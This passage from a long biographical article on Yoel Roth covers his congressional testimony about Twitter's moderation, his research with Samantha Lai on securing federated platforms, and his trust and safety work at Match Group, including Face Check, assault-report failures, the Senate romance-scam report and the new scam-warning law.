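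Roth testified that the ten documents had nothing to do with Hunter Biden, that Twitter never followed up on the clearances, and that the message was a joke about having to make his calendar private. He said no government official had told him that the laptop story was fake or hacked, and he thought another company had raised the rumour of a leak about Hunter Biden. Twitter had not given him access to his old emails, so he was answering partly from memory, but he noted that the FBI had also said the documents were unrelated. Although he had opposed the block, he told Jordan that he "didn't disagree with it enough to object" once his supervisor had passed on the decision, according to the transcript on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site.

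Jordan had a better argument about the accounts that the FBI reported to Twitter. A private company may ban speech that the First Amendment protects from the government. If an agent tells the company that a lawful post breaks its rules, and the company removes the post, the government has obtained a removal it could not have ordered. Roth replied that the FBI had been careful to ask only for a review and never pressed for a particular result. He called its reports "a bit of a mixed bag" that included some highly credible leads on foreign interference, and said he had politely pushed back when it sent lists of American accounts. He thought reporting Americans was a poor use of the bureau's time, but that a request for review did not violate the First Amendment.

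Whether that answer is enough depends on how free a company feels to refuse the FBI, and Roth could speak only for Twitter. He did accept that the law should set boundaries, and his written testimony said that Chairman Comer's bill to restrict how government employees may pressure platforms over content would be "an important step forward". He also supported two bills that would require platforms to give data to independent researchers and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the requirement.

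He gave a similar answer about political campaigns. Byron Donalds showed an October 2020 email listing tweets "to review from the Biden team", with the reply "handled these". Roth said that, according to press reports, the tweets contained nude photographs of Hunter Biden shared without his consent, which broke Twitter's rules whoever reported them. The staff who dealt with campaigns had no say in enforcement. He admitted that outsiders could not check this, and wrote that people reasonably suspect abuse when there is no transparency. Republicans made requests too. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former member of Twitter's safety policy team, testified that she had heard the Trump White House wanted an insulting tweet by the model Chrissy Teigen taken down. Roth's *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023) begins with that episode and considers whether a public editor, the in-house critic that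 some newspapers employ, could help platforms regain trust.

Marjorie Taylor Greene used her time to repeat the charge about the dissertation, accuse Roth of allowing child sexual abuse material on Twitter, and praise Musk for banning 44,000 accounts that promoted it. She left him no time to reply. In his written testimony for the hearing, Roth said Twitter had removed nearly 600,000 accounts for child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2021. Neither number shows how much of the material remained, but Greene's figure is not evidence that Twitter had ignored the problem before Musk took over.

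### Berkeley, Penn and Carnegie

By June 2023 Roth was a technology policy fellow at UC Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy. The essay on legalism and his first paper on federated platforms date from this period. For the 2023–24 academic year he was also a visiting scholar at the Center for Media at Risk, part of Penn's Annenberg School for Communication, with partial funding from the Knight Foundation. He planned to study how governments try to influence technology companies and why researchers and technology workers had become personal targets. The school said he also planned a spring course and was in the early stages of a book about the trade-offs in governing online speech. He joined Match Group partway through that academic year.

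Carnegie's technology and international affairs programme made Roth a nonresident scholar. In October 2026 his page on the Carnegie Endowment's website still listed him in that role, as co-director of its Trust and Safety Tooling Hub and as a Berkeley fellow. The page may be out of date, because it omits Match Group, where he had by then worked for more than two years. The Carnegie positions probably continue, but the Berkeley fellowship is less certain. The page doesn't mention a book, and the one he was planning in 2023 does not seem to have been published.

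### Who moderates a network that nobody owns?

Many people who left Twitter after Musk's purchase tried Mastodon, a federated social network, in which independently run servers exchange posts. Each server, or instance, has its own rules and moderators, who are often volunteers. Moderators can delete their own users' posts, but if a harmful post comes from another server, they can only hide the local copy or cut off that server, which is called "defederating".

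Roth and Samantha Lai, a researcher at Carnegie, studied how well federated networks could defend themselves. An early version came out in June 2023 as the Atlantic Council's *Collective Security in a Federated World*. The full study, *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024), was published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. They concentrated on spam, fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, which moderators often cannot recognise by reading one post at a time, since most of what an account posts may be true, as it was for the Russian account "Crystal Johnson".

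For the study, Roth and Lai collected the published policies, help pages and other documents of twelve services, from Facebook and YouTube to Mastodon and PeerTube. Three reviewers independently rated each tool or policy as absent, partial or complete. When they disagreed, the team tried to ask the developers, and generally chose "partial" if the matter stayed unclear. Roth and Lai also held three group interviews with 32 people, of whom 13 built, ran or moderated federated services, 13 were researchers at civil society organisations and six were academics.

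Nearly every service could delete posts and ban accounts. The gaps were in tools for handling many posts or accounts at once, as some of the ratings for X (Twitter's name since 2023), Bluesky and Mastodon show. Bluesky had promised to federate but was then still a single service.

| Tool or policy | X | Bluesky | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific rules against platform manipulation | Yes | No | No |
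| Automated enforcement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocking harmful links | Yes | No | No |
| Matching copies of known harmful images | Partial | Yes | No |
| Anti-spam checks, such as phone verification | Yes | No | Partial |
| Cutting off whole servers | Not applicable | No | Yes |

These ratings record which tools a company had documented, not how well it used them. X rates well, although Roth had said eight months earlier that trust and safety no longer existed there. The study therefore shows that moderators on federated platforms were badly equipped, but not that users of those platforms saw more abuse than users of X.

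The interviews helped show how the gaps affected moderators. A Mastodon moderator who found an image of child sexual abuse had to download it, upload it to the US clearing house for such reports, and keep it for 90 days before deleting it. Large platforms automate much of this with hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a known image. Thousands of small servers could each buy the same service, but they would be paying repeatedly to check the same image.

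Manipulation is even harder to address because nobody can see the whole network. Analysts at Twitter could search all accounts for suspicious clusters. A Mastodon administrator has full records only for local users, so fake accounts spread across several large servers may look unremarkable on each. Defederation does not help much, since cutting off a large server to remove a few fake accounts would also cut off its ordinary users.

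Roth and Lai mainly proposed that servers share the work of moderation through a central institution, perhaps a nonprofit, where they would pool data and paid analysts would look for coordinated campaigns. The institution could also train moderators, handle appeals against its own mistakes, and deal with companies like Meta and Google, which cannot negotiate with thousands of hobbyists. They also wanted open-source software that would let moderators write automatic rules and pass them on to other servers. One interviewee's model for this was Botmaker, Twitter's system for checking new activity against such rules and acting on matches. Roth and Lai also asked for published data on what any shared institution did.

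Most of the developers and administrators Roth and Lai interviewed agreed that better moderation needed some centralisation, but they disagreed about what form it should take and who should pay for it. Shared blocklists can spare moderators a lot of work, but one interviewee warned that bad actors could circulate lists of marginalised people they wanted to silence. Sharing the evidence behind a decision lets other moderators check it, but also shows spammers how to avoid detection. Roth and Lai concluded that a shared system would need some central control over who could see what, and admitted that people who had joined these networks because they distrusted central authority would be hard to persuade.

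The threat was still partly a forecast. In *Online Safety and the Great Decentralization*, a later article for Tech Policy Press, Lai and Roth called a server named pravda.me a warning sign, but conceded that it was clumsy and had attracted almost no audience. Roth kept working on the subject after joining Match Group. With Lai and others, he wrote about the responsible use of defederation in *New Paradigms in Trust and Safety*. Other contributors included Evan Prodromou, who helped design the protocol Mastodon uses, and Aaron Rodericks, Bluesky's head of trust and safety. In July 2025, on the Revolution.Social podcast episode *Yoel Roth on Banning Trump, Battling Bots*, he discussed how to apply established moderation practices to decentralised networks.

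People who run or support these networks largely agree with his assessment. Rodericks told the moderation company WebPurify that trust and safety already meant meeting "impossible requirements" and that decentralisation made them much harder to meet. He thought nearly all the benefits went to users, who gained control over their data and communities, while platforms became more complex. Some of the shared help that Roth and Lai wanted already existed by August 2024, when Lai appeared on a Flipboard podcast with Jaz-Michael King. King's organisation, IFTAS, supported volunteer moderators.

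There is less agreement about the remedy. The developers of Bonfire, another federated service, want "coordination without centralization". In *The Federated Moderation Toolkit*, they propose a dashboard where moderators of different platforms could view reports, plan responses and share intelligence about threats. This would provide much of what Roth and Lai's interviewees asked for without a central body making the decisions, but somebody would still have to decide which moderators to trust with the intelligence.

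## Trust and safety at Match Group (2024–2026)

Match Group announced in March 2024 that Roth would lead its trust and safety work. He had studied dating apps in his research on Grindr, and now he would work for a company that runs them. He oversees trust and safety for Tinder, Hinge and many smaller services, including Match, Plenty of Fish and OkCupid.

Match Group's website lists Roth as vice president of trust and safety, but Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as senior vice president. The Joint Economic Committee (2025) of the US Congress called him vice president in a September 2025 letter, while Tech Times' *Widow Loses $700,000 to Tinder Romance Scam* (2026) used the senior title in November 2026. The senior title is therefore probably the current one, and Match Group has apparently not updated its page since promoting him.

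At Twitter, Roth's teams had mostly judged public posts. People on a dating app talk in private, and the worst harm usually happens later, on another messaging service or when they meet. Moderators may see little more than a profile and a few messages.

### Prompts, scam detection and Face Check

Match Group's mildest measure is a prompt that asks users to reconsider a message before it is sent if software detects wording that seems abusive. They can still send it. Tinder introduced its version, "Are You Sure?", in 2021, before Roth arrived. He has argued for changing how men behave on the apps, and a prompt may deter a man who would soon regret an insult. It can't protect users from someone who is dangerous in person but writes polite messages.

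It also doesn't help against a romance scam, in which someone feigns a relationship to obtain money, because the messages are usually affectionate. Match Group said it reviewed every profile by software, by hand or both. It said it looked for suspicious language and stolen credit card numbers, and blocked internet addresses from countries it considered high-risk. Tinder also uses machine-learning models trained on past cases to recognize likely scam accounts, and rules that act on particular warning signs. Human moderators then separate the real scammers from the false alarms.

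Roth told the SXSW conference in March 2025 that organised criminal groups were increasingly running romance fraud from sophisticated compounds overseas. Many of the people typing the messages are themselves victims of human trafficking, according to *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026). This is a problem for any test meant to prove that a user is human. Roth admitted at SXSW that Tinder's selfie check was "pretty simple for a human to pass", and said that Match Group had received thousands of selfies with similar backgrounds, probably from a single compound. Irina Manta, a law professor, had pointed out that the pictures a user submitted for verification didn't have to be the ones on the profile.

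Face Check is Match Group's attempt to close both gaps. New users of Tinder and Hinge must take a video selfie, and software tests whether it shows a real person who matches the profile photos. The company also wants to stop people from opening several accounts or returning after a ban, as Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch* (2026), a reprint of an NBC News story, explained. A worker in a scam compound could still pass by using his own photos, but he could no longer use a stranger's, and in principle his face would work for only one account. Because the requirement applies to new users, it does not by itself remove scammers who joined earlier.

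Greig dates the rollout to October 2025, while Tech Times says Tinder introduced Face Check across the United States in early December. These may be the beginning and end of a staged launch. The outlets also give different versions of the company's results:

| Source | Reported fall | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Greig | 70% | Interactions with scam accounts in US pilots |
| Tech Times | More than 70% | Interactions with scammers, bots and other bad actors on Tinder in the US, within a month of the national launch |
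| Inland News Today | About 60% | Exposure to bad actors in every market since the checks began |

Match Group told Congress that the US reduction had lasted for at least seven more months, according to Tech Times. All of these figures come from the company and presumably cover only the bad actors it identified. Still, Senator Maggie Hassan, who led the congressional investigation of Match Group, accepted that the new measures had "dramatically" reduced the number of matches with scammers.

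### Users reported for sexual assault

In February 2025, the Dating App Reporting Project, a group of journalists, published an investigation into how Match Group handled users reported for rape and assault. They found that the company was slow to remove dangerous users even when it had reports about them. It had known of abusive users since 2016, according to GIJN's *Investigating the Systemic Failures Enabling Abuse on Dating Apps*, an article on the journalists' methods. From 2019 it kept the reports in a central database called Sentinel, which Fortune (2025) described in its coverage of a later lawsuit.

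The best-known case is that of Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist. Two women had already reported him when he drugged a third, who escaped in an Uber and reported him to Match Group once the drug wore off. In Michigan Public's *Online dating giant Match Group is slow to remove dangerous daters* (2025), the reporter Emily Elena Dugdale said he was first reported in 2020 and went on assaulting women for years. Hinge promoted him to women as a "standout" date. He stopped only after a survivor went to the police, who arrested him in 2023, and he was later convicted. The failure to remove him therefore happened before Roth joined the company.

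The project also found that Match Group created a new safety team in 2020, after bad press, and promised a transparency report showing how many people had been reported for rape and other abuse. Five years later it had not published one. Dugdale's interviewer said the company had dismantled some of its safety efforts under pressure from Wall Street investors. The promise and most of the delay came before Roth, but he had been in charge of trust and safety for about a year when the investigation appeared. In 2023 he had told Congress that people reasonably suspect abuse when a platform is not transparent. By that reasoning, it seems the company should have published the numbers, though the decision was probably not Roth's alone.

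Survivors filed a lawsuit on 16 December 2025 that accuses Hinge and Tinder of "accommodating rapists". The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit* (2025) reported that they argue the apps could remove serial offenders but don't. Their complaint cites the journalists' investigation. These are allegations, and the claim that the company chose not to remove the men goes further than the finding that it was slow to do so.

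An investor suit that Fortune covered in August 2025 compares what Match Group told the stock market with what the journalists say it already knew. In November 2024, for example, the company disclosed that Tinder's monthly users were falling. The plaintiff alleges that safety problems, rather than "competition or economic considerations", caused the decline, and that the company kept this from shareholders. Roth worked there at the time, but trust and safety staff are not responsible for what a company tells investors. The allegation would also be hard to prove, because people leave dating apps for many reasons, including finding a partner.

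According to Law360's *Match Group Hit With Del. Suit Over Dating App Safety*, another stockholder has asked the Delaware Court of Chancery for access to board records to investigate whether directors adequately monitored reports of sexual assault and other violence. The request does not establish what the directors knew or did.

Match Group settled New Jersey's case in September 2026, agreeing to pay $650,000 and change its business practices, according to NJTODAY.NET's *Dating sites discover all's not fair in love in New Jersey* (2026). State investigators, not a court, had found that the company misled users about whether it screened them for criminal records, in violation of the state's consumer fraud and internet dating safety laws. The dating safety law requires services to disclose clearly whether they do this screening.

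### The Senate inquiry into romance scams

In 2019, long before Roth joined, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint accusing Match Group of profiting from scammers. It alleged that up to 30 per cent of new Match.com members between 2013 and mid-2018 were scammers. The site emailed non-subscribers to say that someone was interested in them, but they had to pay to read or answer the message. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that millions of these emails concerned messages from accounts the company had already flagged for possible fraud. When the recipient was a paying subscriber, Match held back messages from these accounts until it had finished its review. It eventually confirmed about 90 per cent of the accounts as fraudulent.

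The FTC counted nearly 500,000 subscriptions bought between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of such an advertisement. Match Group said it had permanently stopped the practices, and later settled with the commission for $14 million. Roth was not responsible for any of that conduct, but it explains why two senators were unwilling in September 2025 to accept the company's assurances about fraud without evidence.

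Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, asking for records going back to January 2022. They quoted Roth's remarks at SXSW and Rascoff's promise to put users ahead of short-term profit, which he had called a change from how the company "operated historically". They wanted to know how long fraudulent accounts lasted, how the apps' algorithms treated them, and how much the company spent on safety. Over the following year, Match Group voluntarily handed over more than 670 pages of internal documents, according to *Casi 1,5 millones de estafadores hicieron match en las app de citas* (Bahamonde, 2026). Congressional investigators also interviewed Roth.

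Hassan released the resulting report, *Outmatched*, on 13 October 2026. Its most widely quoted finding is that nearly 1.5 million accounts run by scammers or other bad actors got at least one US match on Tinder or Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. Almost 500,000 of them swapped contact details with a user. The second figure is probably the better measure of danger, because Match Group can no longer see a conversation once it moves to another service. Neither figure measures how many people lost money. It is also unclear how many of the 1.5 million were romance scammers, and the investigators criticised Match Group for combining scammers with spam when it described its work.

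The committee also found that profile views for the median scammer on Tinder rose by more than 700 per cent worldwide between May 2024 and December 2025. Baller Alert's *Tinder Romance Scams*, an article on an entertainment site that cites the report, states that a typical scammer's profile had fewer than 70 views before Tinder banned it in May 2024, and more than 500 in December 2025. These figures measure views per scammer, not the number of scammers. A profile collects more views if it survives longer, or if the app shows it to more people in the same time.

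Another, less damning possibility is that Tinder became better at keeping out clumsy scammers, whom it would otherwise have banned almost at once. The typical scammer left on the app would then be more capable, and the median would rise even if the total fell. But Face Check did not reach the whole United States until the last month of the period, so this probably explains only part of the increase.

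Tinder's recommendations seem to have made matters worse. The committee concluded that the app showed people scammers and other bad actors more readily than ordinary users, and that Match Group "knew" this. In their 2025 letter, the senators had suggested how this could happen. A Match Group patent from 2016 describes a system that predicts which future matches will work from the number and duration of messages between matched users. Scammers reply warmly to everyone and keep conversations going, so such a system may rate them as good matches. The senators cited 2012 research by Luiz Augusto Pizzato and colleagues, who had found that some dating recommendation systems favoured fraudulent users because those users always replied positively. Tinder may not have worked in quite this way in 2025, but the committee's conclusion is consistent with that research.

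### Were the detection models years old?

According to the committee, internal documents from the second half of 2025 showed that Tinder had not updated most of its scam-detection models in years. Bahamonde describes one from August 2025, which stated that the performance of several models had declined because the company had not retrained them on recent data or with current techniques. Scammers change their scripts and photographs when the old ones stop working, so a model trained on old cases gradually becomes worse at detecting scams.

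The other defences had problems too. Match Group's staff had found that scammers quickly got around the rules, which the company had added piecemeal. The systems also flagged so many innocent users that moderators could not keep up. Stricter rules would catch more scammers but flag even more innocent users, so a company in this position needs better models, not just a lower threshold for suspicion.

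A senior researcher at an AI safety firm told the committee that Tinder would need to retrain its models at least monthly, depending on how it monitored them. The researcher said that a company retraining only once or twice a year "did not take fraud detection seriously". This is one expert's opinion, and a model may go longer without retraining if its results hold up. The August 2025 document is more troubling because Match Group's own employees had recorded in it that the results were not holding up.

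According to Greig, a company official called the claim that some models had gone years without an update "false and misleading", which contradicts the committee's reading of the documents. Roth spoke more generally, telling Greig's publication that Match Group had made the largest safety advances in its history while it was dealing with the committee. Tech Times quoted him at greater length, objecting that the report misrepresented how much Match Group had invested in safety over the years and how much of the work it had already done. His complaint could be fair even if the committee was right about the models, since a company may spend heavily on safety and still neglect an important part of it.

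Match Group deployed new detection models from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, including one that examines whole profiles for signs of fraud. In 2026 it also added 169 automated rules against inauthentic accounts and revised 108 others. Greig writes that the company adopted the newer profile model after the committee pressed it, while Match Group says that much of its safety work, including Face Check, was already under way. The dates partly support the company. Its staff had described the outdated models in August 2025, a month before the senators wrote, and it could hardly have designed Face Check in the few weeks between their letter and the rollout. But this also means that Match Group knew about the weakness before Congress intervened.

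### What Roth could have changed

The rise in scammers' profile views happened entirely during Roth's tenure, as did the matches of early 2025. If Tinder had neglected its outdated models for years by late 2025, the neglect almost certainly began before he arrived, but it continued for well over a year after he did. It is less clear how much authority he had over the engineers who maintained Tinder's models or its recommendations. A head of trust and safety can ask for a model to be retrained without controlling the budget or staff needed to do it. If Face Check has worked as well as the company reports, Roth also deserves some of the credit.

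His broader defence is that romance scams are "a cross-platform, societal problem that no company can solve alone". Greig reported that he gave this as the reason Match Group joins and helps fund cross-industry work against online scams. The reasoning resembles Roth and Lai's argument about federated networks, where no single server can see a whole campaign. A dating app carries the first few messages of a scam, a messaging service carries the rest, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange handles the money, so a warning from any of them could help the others.

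One woman who gave evidence to the committee had joined Tinder in 2025 after her husband's death. She met a man who claimed to live in New Jersey and then said he needed money because of trouble on an oil rig, an arrest in Mexico and a heart attack. After she realised he was a fraud, another group offered to recover her money through a fake cryptocurrency scheme. She lost more than $700,000 in total. As Roth argues, Tinder could not have stopped the later payments by itself. But another victim told the committee that she had found more profiles on Plenty of Fish with her scammer's photographs, reported them, and received no reply. Plenty of Fish could have answered that report without another company's help, and Tinder could also decide by itself the order in which it showed people profiles.

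### The law on scam warnings

Donald Trump signed the Romance Scam Prevention Act on 20 October 2026, a week after Hassan released the committee's findings. The Senate had passed it unanimously in late September, where Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, backed it. David Valadao, a Republican from California, introduced it in the House after hearing from constituents who had lost money to scammers. Americans reported losing $1.47 billion to romance scams in 2025, according to *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (Shiel, 2026).

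The law requires a dating service that bans an account for fraud to notify everyone who has communicated with that account. Some services already removed such accounts, but a victim who had moved to another messaging app might never learn of the ban and could keep sending money for months. A notice can reach her after she has moved, when the dating app has no other way to intervene.

A service can send the warning only after it has identified the scammer, so the warning's value depends on the detection systems that the committee found inadequate at Tinder. Mistakes will also do more harm. When software wrongly flagged a user, the burden used to fall mainly on moderators and on the user who lost an account. Now a service that mistakenly bans someone for fraud will have to send a fraud warning about that person to everyone they have been talking to.
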